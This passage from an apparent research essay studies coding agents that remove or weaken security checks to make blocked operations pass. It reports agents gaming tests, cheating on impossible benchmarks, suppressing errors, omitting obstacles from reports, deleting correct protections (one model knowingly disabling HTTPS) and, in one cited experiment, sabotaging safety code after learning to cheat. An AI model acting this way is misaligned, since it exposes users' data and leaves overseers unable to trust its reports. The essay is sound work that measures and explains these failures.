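However, these cases can't show how often such reviewers fail, because the collection leaves out patches that became secure after a reviewer caught a flaw and the engineer fixed it. Also, 20 of the 115 failures came from runs with no review step. The reviewers' misses do show that a reviewer based on the same model can overlook an obvious gap, particularly when it checks only whether the feature works.

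The frameworks also tended to fail on the same tasks. In 26 tasks, at least three of them produced the same type of vulnerability, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. The shared model is one likely reason, but the frameworks also received the same tasks and closely related prompts. That model, GPT-4o-mini, is now small and old, and the study doesn't show how a current one would do.

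### Agents that put running code first

DAPLab describes agents' habits but does not give a rate. In work it finished in November 2025, the group built more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit. It recorded hundreds of failures, from small display bugs to crashes, and sorted them into nine patterns.

In a pattern directly relevant to blocked operations, the agents prioritized getting code to run over making it correct, and they repeatedly suppressed errors instead of showing them to the user. In a journal application, for instance, the server failed to summarize an entry. The agent's code caught the error and logged it in the developer console, while the user kept seeing "Generating…".

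In that example, the suppressed error came from an ordinary failure, so the user lost only a summary. Suppressing a refusal can do more harm, as in the earlier example where the server logged the refusal and deleted the invoice anyway.

DAPLab also found that agents tend to choose the easiest way to satisfy a request and often ignore safety checks. Its example is an agent that failed to separate ordinary users from administrators, which looks like an omission rather than a removal. The group doesn't describe an agent deleting validation, relaxing a database policy or disabling a login to clear an error. The finding makes such removals more believable, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the results table marks only which tools showed which patterns.

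### Working protections that get the blame

The models discussed so far all date from 2025 or earlier. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, is also closer to the invoice example in one respect, because somebody reports a problem and blames something that is correct.

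The benchmark has 365 tasks. In each, the agent either inherits correct work or completes it during the session. The agent then receives an accusation, usually in a message or a document, that doesn't prescribe a remedy. The files contain the reasons for the current state, but the agent can't access the facts that would disprove the accusation, for example because they are on another company's system. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Afterwards, a script runs a fixed series of events against the agent's final work, and the run counts as damaged if any of them fails.

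In one task, a firewall rule for an online shop's checkout blocks a range of internet addresses linked to credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords in bulk. A colleague from the partnerships team writes that the addresses belong to a partner, that the rule is keeping the partner out of the checkout, and that a deal is at risk. The agent can read the record of the original incident but can't confirm who uses the addresses. Relaxing the rule would satisfy the colleague but could let the attackers back in.

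Another task looks even more like a blocked operation. Only the owner may read a folder of secret files, and according to a message, the deployment program can't read it. The agent has already read in a project file that it tends to make permissions too tight and should restore service quickly. The easy fix is to loosen the permissions.

With Claude Code as the harness, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5 to 60.1 per cent:

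| Model | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.1% |

These rates cover six kinds of damage, only one of which is security weakening. The others are rollbacks, deletions, rerouting, tampering with files and chains of further changes. An agent that breaks a correct rounding function in a billing program counts as much as one that opens a firewall. The accusations in the benchmark are also false by design, whereas in ordinary work a colleague who complains that a partner is blocked may well be right.

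In one run, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved certificate setting for a certificate mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting, even though it had found that no replacement certificate existed and recognised that the deletion would disable HTTPS, the encrypted connection to the site. Three other models, given the same evidence, kept the setting and asked for verification from the certificate provider.

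Finding the right evidence lowered the risk but did not remove it. Claude Sonnet 5 still damaged the work in 8 per cent of the runs in which it had cited the relevant evidence before making any change, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 19 per cent.

The damage rate also depends on the harness. Grok 4.5 caused damage in 27.3 per cent of runs in Claude Code and 43.1 per cent in OpenCode, another coding agent. A rate measured in one harness may therefore not hold when a team switches to another.

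Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four harnesses. Without a safeguard, the two models caused damage in 41.9 per cent of runs. The rate was 13.2 per cent with a written rule that the agent must have new evidence, verifiable in the workspace, before undoing verified work. It was 10.8 per cent with a gate that blocked irreversible actions when the transcript showed signs that the agent was giving in to the accusation.

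These are large reductions, but an agent that never changed anything after an accusation would get a perfect damage score on this benchmark. Mao and colleagues leave justified complaints to future work, so it is unclear how often the same safeguards would stop an agent from correcting a check that is wrong.

### What a direct measurement would take

A direct test would start with a program, such as the invoice application, in which a working check has just blocked an operation. In each of many runs, researchers would give an agent the error message, ask for a fix, and then test whether the owner can save an invoice and whether a stranger is still blocked from reading it.

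They would also need a comparison group with the same application and the same request, but with an ordinary fault behind the failure, such as a misspelled column name. The Terraform results show that models lose some protections simply by rewriting a file, so a missing policy after a repair doesn't prove that the refusal prompted the removal. If the policy disappeared much more often when it had caused the error, the difference would measure how often the error led to the removal. Until somebody runs such a comparison, it would be a mistake to quote 3.3, 13.8 or 43.7 per cent as the rate at which models delete checks to clear errors.

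## Why deleting a check counts as a fix

Even without a direct measurement, there is reason to expect models to delete checks that cause errors, because the repair loop usually ends once the failing command or test passes, and deleting the check makes it pass.

Let *T* be the set of tests available during the repair, and let *P(T)* be the set of patches that pass every test in *T*. Suppose *T* holds only functional tests, such as one in which a signed-in customer saves an invoice. Deleting the check then belongs to *P(T)*:

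1. No functional test requires the program to refuse anything.
2. All a check does is refuse operations, so deleting it can't make a working operation fail. Every test that passed before still passes.
3. If only the check stood in the way of the failing operation, that operation now succeeds and its test passes too.

The correct repair also belongs to *P(T)*. It differs from the deletion only when someone attempts a forbidden operation, and no test in *T* covers that case.

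Real checks don't always fit this description. A validation function may also convert the text "3" into a number, so deleting it can break a later calculation, and a functional test might then catch the deletion.

Removing a check may also expose a second error. If the `owner_id` column in the invoice example were declared `not null`, disabling row-level security would replace the policy error with an error about the empty column. The agent would then probably fill in the owner, which is the correct repair, and the test would pass. But row-level security would still be off, and no error would prompt the agent to turn it back on.

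Adding a refusal test *r* can only shrink the set, because every patch in *P(T ∪ {r})* is also in *P(T)*. How much it shrinks depends on the test. If *r* requires that visitors who haven't signed in get no invoices, it rules out disabling row-level security on a table those visitors have grants for, but not changing the policy to `using (true)`, which exposes the invoices only to other signed-in customers.

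### What favours the deletion

*P(T)* contains many patches, and the model has to write one of them. The error message makes the deletion easy to find. In the invoice example, the error message includes the term "row-level security" and the table name `invoices`, which is enough for the model to write the command that disables the policy. To write the correct repair, the model must open the server code, notice that the insert leaves `owner_id` empty and find out where the application keeps the verified user, and it could make a mistake at any of these steps.

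Deleting the check is also usually a short edit, often a single line. The correct repair in the invoice example is short too, since it only adds one field to an existing line. Length matters more when the true cause is spread over several files, such as when an application has to pass the user's identity through five functions that never needed it before.

There are also more ways to defeat a check than to satisfy it. An agent could disable the policy, drop it, replace its conditions with `true`, add a looser policy beside it or connect with the secret key. With the policy in force, the database accepts the invoice only if `owner_id` is the customer's own identifier. An agent that tried edits at random would therefore defeat the check more often than it found the correct repair.

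Some older repair programs edited code almost at random, and researchers have examined what they produced. Language models don't edit at random, and habits learned from developers' code may make them more or less likely to delete a check than random editing would.

### GenProg and Kali

Automated program repair is older than language models. Generate-and-validate repair systems make many small changes to a faulty program, run the tests on each version and accept one that passes. GenProg, the best known, uses a genetic algorithm that favours versions that pass more tests. RSRepair searches at random, and AE tries to skip equivalent patches.

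The reported results were impressive. GenProg's developers counted 55 repairs among 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the published patches and read the ones that passed:

| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible and equivalent to one deletion | Defects correctly repaired |
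|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

"Deletion" here includes inserting a `return` or `exit` that makes the program skip the code after it. Many patches looked more complicated but had the same effect as deleting one statement or block.

Most of the examined patches passed only because of flaws in the test scripts. For libtiff, a library that handles TIFF images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error and did not check the image it produced. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched copy, so a patch that crashed PHP could register as a pass.

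Qi and colleagues found a common pattern behind the plausible deletions. One test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. When the feature was a security check, the program lost that protection. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow wrongly rejected something it should have accepted. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run code. In another program, fbc, the patches removed a check that was too strict but did prevent a buffer overflow.

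In both programs the check was at fault, unlike the policy in the invoice example. Even so, the right fix was to correct it, because the danger it guarded against remained. The tests included a case where the check fired wrongly but none where it needed to fire.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It could force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, insert a `return`, or delete a statement. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, at least as many of each as any of the three more elaborate systems. So a high pass rate on those tests was not evidence that a system could repair anything.

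Kali's three correct patches show that deleting code is sometimes the right fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes one of them, for a PHP function that compares parts of strings. The patch was equivalent to the developers' fix, which removed an entire `if` statement.

Better tests blocked GenProg's incorrect patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and none after they added two more tests. One likely reason is that GenProg could not construct the correct patches. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises a larger and more encouraging study of GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs, in which test suites with higher coverage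 led to better patches.

A language model is in a better position than GenProg because it can write the correct repair, so it should often still have a workable fix when deleting the check is ruled out. That ability also makes deleting a check harder to excuse.

### Rewarding a model for passing tests

Unlike GenProg, a language model can learn from its accepted patches through reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tests are a convenient way to score coding tasks. If the score depends only on *T*, deleting a check scores as high as repairing the code it blocked.

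An illustrative calculation shows how this could strengthen a preference for deletion. Suppose a model faces many blocked operations like the one in the invoice example. When it attempts the correct repair, the tests pass 60 per cent of the time, because the model sometimes misreads the code or breaks something else. When it deletes the check, they pass 95 per cent of the time. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If the model chooses deletion with probability *p*, its expected reward is:

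```text
0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 + 0.35p
```

The reward rises with *p* all the way to 1, so the best policy under this scoring is always to delete.

Suppose the model starts at *p* = 0.2. In 1,000 attempts it deletes the check 200 times and passes 190 times, and it tries the correct repair 800 times and passes 480 times. Deletions make up 20 per cent of the attempts but 28 per cent of the 670 that earned a reward. A very simple training method would keep the rewarded attempts and teach the model to reproduce that mix. If the pass rates stayed the same, the share of deletions would grow as follows:

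| Rounds of training | Attempts that delete the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 96% |

The correct repair loses ground even though it usually passes, because what counts is how it compares with the alternative.

In practice, the pass rates would change, because training also makes a model better at correct repairs. If correct repairs also passed 95 per cent of the time, the reward would favour neither choice and the share of deletions would stay at 20 per cent. On these assumptions, the reward favours deletion most where the correct repair is hard. If the reward also depended on an effective refusal test, it would favour the correct repair instead, because deleting the check would earn nothing.

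AI developers call the general problem reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended. NIST, the United States' standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter it as they train models on complex tasks such as software development. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and later tried to sabotage code for the safety study itself. Because the researchers gave it hints, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find such shortcuts unaided.

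Models can delete checks, and a reward based on functional tests would favour doing so, but a given model may have deleted a check for another reason. An agent that disables the invoice policy may have judged the policy wrong, copied a fix it had seen in developers' code or never opened the server file, and the diff would look the same in every case. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and include refusal tests in the scoring for only one.

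### How often models exploit weak tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models will exploit a weak test to get a pass. It changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, then told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. No honest solution could pass, so every pass counted as cheating.

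When one test had a wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real projects with many files. When two tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54 per cent. On short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9 per cent.

In a repair loop, where agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate across models on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent. The feedback also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, so removing it to reduce cheating would also lower that pass rate.

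Instructions had a much larger effect. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under a loose prompt to 1 per cent under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for a person cut its rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Some of the cheating apparently happened because the models had no other acceptable way to finish.

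These rates don't carry over to security checks. In ImpossibleBench, honest attempts always failed, but a blocked operation can be repaired correctly and pass, so the pressure to take a shortcut should be weaker. However, the models in ImpossibleBench had explicit instructions that ruled out the shortcut, while a developer who writes "Saving an invoice fails. Please fix it" has not told the agent to keep the policy.

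Newer models still exploit tests, in one case so often that it upset a measurement of the model's ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

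| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness, but says that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

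Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports a model's safety tests, includes a similar measure. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking*, the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems without a warning and still cheated on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent without the warning and 37.5 per cent with it.

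Models cheat less often when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as skipping a verification step. The models took the shortcut in 0 to 13.9 per cent of cases. These tasks are closer to what an agent faces when an operation is blocked, but none of these benchmarks specifically scores the removal of a security check.

More recent results vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The problem therefore seems to persist in some newer models, though a capable model apparently need not exploit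 every weak test it meets.

A model that rarely exploits tests also won't necessarily report its work candidly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A developer who reads only the agent's closing message might then learn that invoices save correctly, but not that a policy had been blocking them.

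### When test feedback makes a program easier to attack

Functional tests may also affect security when a model writes a program from scratch. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, had 15 models write network software and then attacked the results. Each model worked inside Claude Code under three conditions:

- In the first, it had a description of what the program should do and one attempt, with no way to run its code.
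- In the second, it could also run a small set of functional tests, with up to three rounds of repair if any failed.
- In the third, it had the tests and a full security specification as well.

When MiniMax-2.5 wrote programs that forward web requests, 25 per cent of attacks on its code succeeded in the first condition, 42 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent introduced a weakness while repairing code to pass the tests.

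The sample is too small to support that explanation. Each condition had three programs and four attacks, or about 12 runs, so the percentages correspond to roughly three, five and three successful attacks. Chance could easily produce a difference of two. Every program written with tests also passed them the first time the researchers' harness ran them, so the harness never sent a failure back for repair. The agent could have run the tests and changed its code earlier in the session, but the published results don't show that it did. For the median model, no attack on this kind of program succeeded in any condition.

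The same study found a much larger difference when Kimi-2.6 wrote programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. An attacker can send overlapping fragments so that different machines reconstruct different messages, so a secure program discards the whole message if any fragments overlap. In the first condition, at most 9 per cent of attacks succeeded against any model's reassembly programs, including Kimi-2.6's. In the second, Kimi-2.6's three programs passed every functional test, but 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear result (88 per cent) succeeded. With the security specification, 2 of 27 succeeded.

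Kimi-2.6's programs from the second condition sorted the fragments and joined them, but omitted the overlap rule entirely. The model's instructions had listed the rule, but the tests only required correct reassembly and never a refusal. The study can't establish that the tests caused the omissions, because it had only three programs per condition and access to a command line changed at the same time as access to tests. Most models did not get worse with tests, and the median success rate of attacks on reassembly programs was 2 per cent without tests and 0 per cent with them.

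## What models know about the purpose of a check

Rewards for passing tests may be only part of the reason models remove security checks. A model may also just be matching patterns, repeating edits that cleared similar errors in its training data, with no representation of why the check exists.

That claim can mean three different things. In the invoice example, they would look like this:

- **Missing information.** Nothing the model has opened gives the reason for the policy, because the promise of confidentiality is in a contract outside the project.
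- **Missing inference.** The files contain enough to work the reason out. The policy is called "owners only", the table holds invoices and the application has many customers. The model could conclude that strangers must not read an invoice, but it never does.
- **Unused knowledge.** The model does represent the fact that strangers must be kept out, but something else determines the edit, such as a habit of clearing errors.

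A comment in the SQL file would supply missing information. Asking the model what the policy is for might lead it to make an inference it had missed. Neither would necessarily help if the model already has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

To keep a check working, a model doesn't need to know everything about its purpose. It needs to know which requests the application should refuse. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, make this exact. For every possible request *q*, an intended policy *P* gives the answer "allow" or "deny", and the code gives its own answer, *P_impl*. The two can disagree in two ways:

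```text
Too loose:   P(q) = deny    but  P_impl(q) = allow
Too strict:  P(q) = allow   but  P_impl(q) = deny
```

A blocked operation shows only that *P_impl(q)* is "deny". If *P(q)* is "allow", the check is too strict and needs correcting. If *P(q)* is "deny", the check is right and the calling code has to send a different request, as in the invoice example. The model can read *P_impl* in the code but has to get *P* from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that web applications rarely document the intended policy, so the source code is often the only specification.

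### What models could have copied from developers

Developers were turning off checks long before models wrote code. Two 2012 studies, one by Georgiev and colleagues and one by Fahl and colleagues, documented developers disabling certificate validation, which confirms that a program is connected to the right server. Fischer and colleagues (2017) and Meng and colleagues (2018) studied Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where accepted answers sometimes clear an error by turning off a protection.

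On that site, the person who asked a question can mark an answer as the solution, which makes it the "accepted" answer. The mark tends to show that the error went away, as a passed functional test does. Someone who learned only from such exchanges would see an error message, an edit that disables a protection and a sign that the edit worked, but might never see what the protection was for.

This record shows what some developers did and recommended, but not that models remove checks because they learned from it. Public code and discussion also include correct repairs and warnings against bad ones, and later training can strengthen or weaken either habit.

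There is some evidence that models reproduce the result. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) tested two small models on 51 Python tasks in which certificate validation could go wrong. CodeQL flagged faulty validation in 3 answers from Llama-3.1-8B (5.9 per cent) and 10 from Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B (19.6 per cent). But the models were writing isolated functions, so no certificate error prompted them to switch anything off.

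Models also imitate the surrounding code. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models were more likely to write bugs when the surrounding code already contained them. An agent might therefore add another `verify=False` to a project that already has it in several files, regardless of what the agent knows about certificates.

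To test whether models remove checks because they are copying well-known answers, researchers could reword the error messages. A model that is copying should remove a check more often when the error is a famous one, such as `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`, than when the check reports the same failure in words that appear nowhere online. If the rewording makes no difference, the model is probably responding to the code or to the request for a fix rather than recalling an answer to that message.

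### Security concepts inside code models

A model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it lacks a concept or has it but doesn't use it. Some researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether code is vulnerable, from the activations.

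Wendlinger and colleagues looked for a concept of security in six models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They showed each model a secure and an insecure version of the same code, labelled A and B, and added one of the letters as the answer. They recorded the activations at that letter and subtracted the average for insecure answers from the average for secure ones. The difference is a direction in activation space that should point from insecure to secure. They varied which version came first so that the direction couldn't just encode a preference for A or B.

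In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of answer separated clearly at layer 15 of 32, but not at the plotted early and late layers. The directions for Python, C++ and Java were similar. At layers 20 to 25, insecure samples also clustered by type of flaw, including improper input validation, although some clusters overlapped.

They then added the direction to the activations while the models wrote code, a method called steering. On a benchmark of 91 coding prompts, this raised the share of answers that passed both functional and security tests from 52.8 to 60.3 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Subtracting the direction lowered it to 47.3 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised the share from 49.7 to 52.9 per cent, but subtracting it gave 50.6 per cent, slightly above the original share. The direction influences what the models write, but subtracting it does not always have the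 opposite effect to adding it.

Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while writing them. Their example is a password function that uses MD5, an outdated hashing method. The model's activations point towards "insecure" at the relevant words. The model may represent the danger of stolen passwords, or it may only associate the name "MD5" with criticism, which takes much less understanding.

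Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, found a sharper limit on what such a direction captures. They tested eight open models, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, on C code from before and after real security fixes. The vulnerable version lay further along the direction than the fixed one in 87 to 88 per cent of pairs not used to find the direction, where chance would give 50 per cent. This held across most layers.

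A probe did much worse when it was given one piece of code without its partner. Its best score was 0.648, which means it ranked a random vulnerable sample as riskier than a random fixed one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The same kind of probe was much better at telling types of flaw apart, with a median score of 0.877. Probes could thus extract more from the models' activations about what kind of flaw the code might have than about whether it had one.

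Melo and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for these results. They kept both versions of a pair together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so a probe couldn't benefit from having seen the other half. Vulnerable code was 20 per cent longer on average in their main dataset, but the best single-sample scores were about 0.64 to 0.66 after they removed the effect of length. They could not rule out that the direction partly captures whether a developer has edited the code, because every pair contains the code before and after a change. Testing this would require similar pairs from ordinary refactoring, which are scarce for C.

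The gap between the two scores suggests that an agent in a repair loop may be poor at detecting a missing protection from the current code alone, even if the same model would detect it well when shown the code before and after the deletion. But none of these tests included a check that had just blocked an operation, and the models were far smaller than those in current coding agents.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

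A successful probe shows that researchers can extract information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. If a prompt contains `verify=False`, traces of those words will probably survive into later layers, and a probe can learn to associate them with insecure code. The probe would then succeed even if the model had not learned that an attacker could pose as the server, and even if the traces didn't affect its choice of edit.

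To find out whether a component matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Yan and Yao did this with Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. They collected safe and vulnerable Python answers to the same tasks, covering five types of flaw, and trained a separate probe on every layer and every head.

The best layer for each type of flaw gave an accuracy of 71 to 87 per cent. Yan and Yao then switched off heads one at a time and measured how strongly the model still preferred the safe answer:

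```text
margin = score(safe answer) − score(vulnerable answer)
effect = average margin without the head − average margin with it
```

The score is the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. A negative effect means the head was helping the model prefer safe code.

A head's rank by probe accuracy barely predicted its effect. The correlation ranged from −0.072 to 0.023 across the five types of flaw (0 means no relationship). For each type, the head with the largest effect ranked 64th or lower by probe accuracy.

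The correlation supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. Yan and Yao switched off only the 256 heads with the best probes, so the result doesn't cover the other 768. They also kept the sign of each effect, so strong positive and negative effects among the easiest heads to probe could have cancelled out.

Steering gives a more practical comparison between the heads with the best probes and those with the strongest measured effects. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code, CodeQL flagged 54.9 per cent of Llama's answers without steering. Steering the heads with the best probes reduced that to 52.9 per cent, while steering those with the strongest measured effects reduced it to 17.6 per cent. For unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads data that can run code, both methods worked about equally well. These are best-case results because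 Yan and Yao chose the settings on the same questions they evaluated on.

Improper certificate validation is the flaw tested that most resembles a disabled check. It was also the easiest to detect: in Llama, probes on 960 of the 1,024 heads had at least 65 per cent accuracy. Steering heads didn't reduce the flaw in Llama, but only 3 of 51 answers had it to begin with. Qwen had more room for improvement, yet 10 answers were flawed both before and after steering. So information about a flaw can be present in nearly all of a model's heads without giving researchers an easy way to change what the model writes.

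These results make it plausible that models have knowledge they don't use, but they don't show that this includes the purpose of a check. The probes in these studies separate safe code from vulnerable code. None tests for a specific fact such as "this policy keeps one customer from reading another's invoices", and a model could make the general distinction without knowing that fact.

### Explaining a flaw and repairing it

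A model's explanations are also evidence of its knowledge. Agyekum and Santos cite an earlier study by Yan and colleagues in which over 98 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations of vulnerabilities were accurate, but guided repair did not always remove the underlying problem.

When a model accurately explains a security flaw, it is hard to argue that it lacked the relevant information or could not draw the conclusion. But if its repair fails, the model may have lacked skill rather than ignored what it knew. Someone can correctly explain why a query is open to attack and still make a mistake when rewriting it.

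Deleting a check is different, because keeping it requires no skill. A clearer example is therefore the run described earlier, in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a certificate setting knowing this would disable the site's HTTPS, so missing information about the consequence can't explain the edit. One run doesn't show how often this happens, and the pressure came from a person's accusation rather than from an error message alone.

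### Repairs of broken access control

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that current models can work out and enforce an intended policy. They collected 46 real vulnerabilities in which a web application allowed something it should have refused. These vulnerabilities come from six applications written in PHP, Go, Java and Python, including the medical records system OpenEMR and the file-sharing platform Nextcloud.

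Each model received source code and a description of the vulnerability and how to exploit it. Its patch counted as effective only if it blocked an attack and still let a legitimate user do what they were entitled to. Liu and colleagues ran each model three times on each vulnerability, without network access so that it couldn't look up the official fix.

| Set-up | Effective patches |
|---|---|
| Eight models, one attempt, only the files changed by the official fix | 37.7% |
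| The same models, with error messages when a patch could not be applied | 51.2% |
| The same models, also able to request any file in the project | 66.0% |
| Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex | 77.9% |

More than a third of the first patches could not be applied because they had formatting errors, such as wrong line counts, so the improvement from 37.7 to 51.2 per cent has little to do with understanding access control.

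The further improvement to 66.0 per cent is more informative because it came when the models could read more of the project. In one case without that access, Kimi K2.7-Code had to make XWiki, a program for shared documents, check whether an account was disabled before switching it back on. Its patch looked for a property called `disabled`, but XWiki stores a property called `active`, which is 0 for disabled accounts. The patch had the right purpose, but the model had to guess how XWiki records that an account is disabled because it hadn't received the file that defines `active`.

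Liu and colleagues also classified why patches failed. A patch could put the check in the wrong place, miss some of the affected operations, use an unreliable mechanism or enforce the wrong policy. The last problem was the most common. When models saw only selected files, 31.6 per cent of the patches that could be applied and built enforced the wrong policy, compared with 18.3 per cent when models could request other files. Missing information seems to account for a good part of these errors. Some of the improvement may instead come from the extra turns, since a model could make up to ten rounds of requests before writing its patch.

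A language model assigned these labels. Its judgement about the policy agreed with the majority of three human reviewers for 92.6 per cent of a sample of 108 failed patches.

#### When a model's patch was better than the official one

Six of the 46 official patches had defects, and for each of them at least one model wrote a better patch.

In OpenEMR, a patient could open another patient's appointment by changing a number in the request. The official patch searched a list of the patient's own appointments, using a function that returns the position of a match. The first position is 0, which PHP treats as false, so the patch refused patients access to the first appointment on their own list. The mistake remained for almost two years. Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided it by looking up the appointment's owner in the database and comparing the owner with the signed-in patient.

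Another OpenEMR flaw let receptionists view and write prescriptions. The official patch passed the name `prescriptions` to the application's permission system instead of the code `rx`, so it locked out doctors as well. The project corrected the patch the day after a user reported the problem. Kimi K2.7-Code used `rx` from the start.

The third case is in Apache InLong, a system for moving data between services. Users could delete data sources belonging to other groups, and the official patch added a permission check to three operations. Several models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, also added the check to a related operation, `forceDelete`, without being asked. Liu and colleagues confirmed that `forceDelete` was vulnerable too and reported the flaw, which had gone unnoticed for more than three years. The project fixed it in June 2026.

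These patches show that models can produce sound access control in unfamiliar code, which counts against the idea that they lack the concept. But the two OpenEMR cases are weaker evidence that models understand a check's purpose than they seem. Both official patches were meant to enforce the right policy and failed over a technical detail, so the models did better on that detail. In InLong, a good pattern matcher would also add the same guard to a similar function, so a model could protect the right operations by matching patterns.

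The comparison also favours the models, because each vulnerability received up to 78 model patches across all the set-ups, and one good patch is enough to beat a defective official one. Five of the 46 official patches failed a test, so 89 per cent passed both tests, while the best agent averaged 79 per cent. The models may also have benefited from memorised fixes, since most of the vulnerabilities became public around 2022. However, Liu and colleagues found almost no exact copies of official fixes in the patches they sampled, and no model could have memorised a fix for `forceDelete`.

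The largest difference from the invoice example is that the prompt described what was wrong. A description of an attack gives much of the intended policy because it identifies a request that the application must refuse. The models were also asked to add protection. A developer who reports only that saving an invoice fails gives the model neither the policy nor a reason to think about attackers.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

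Researchers could separate missing information, missing inference and unused knowledge by giving an agent the same failing program under three conditions:

1. **Hidden.** The project contains the check but no explanation of it. The agent receives the error message and a request to fix it.
2. **Stated.** A comment beside the check gives its purpose, such as "Customers compete with one another and must not see each other's invoices." It doesn't tell the agent to keep the check.
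3. **Asked.** The project is the same as in the hidden condition, but before editing anything the agent must say what the check is for. Nobody corrects its answer.

Researchers would score each run as in the direct measurement proposed earlier, by testing both the owner's access and a stranger's. If removals are common in the hidden condition, each explanation predicts a different pattern in the other two:

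| Explanation | Purpose stated | Agent asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Removals become rare | Removals stay common, and answers are wrong or vague |
| Missing inference | Removals become rare | Removals become rare, and answers are right |
| Unused knowledge | Removals stay common | Removals stay common, and answers are right |

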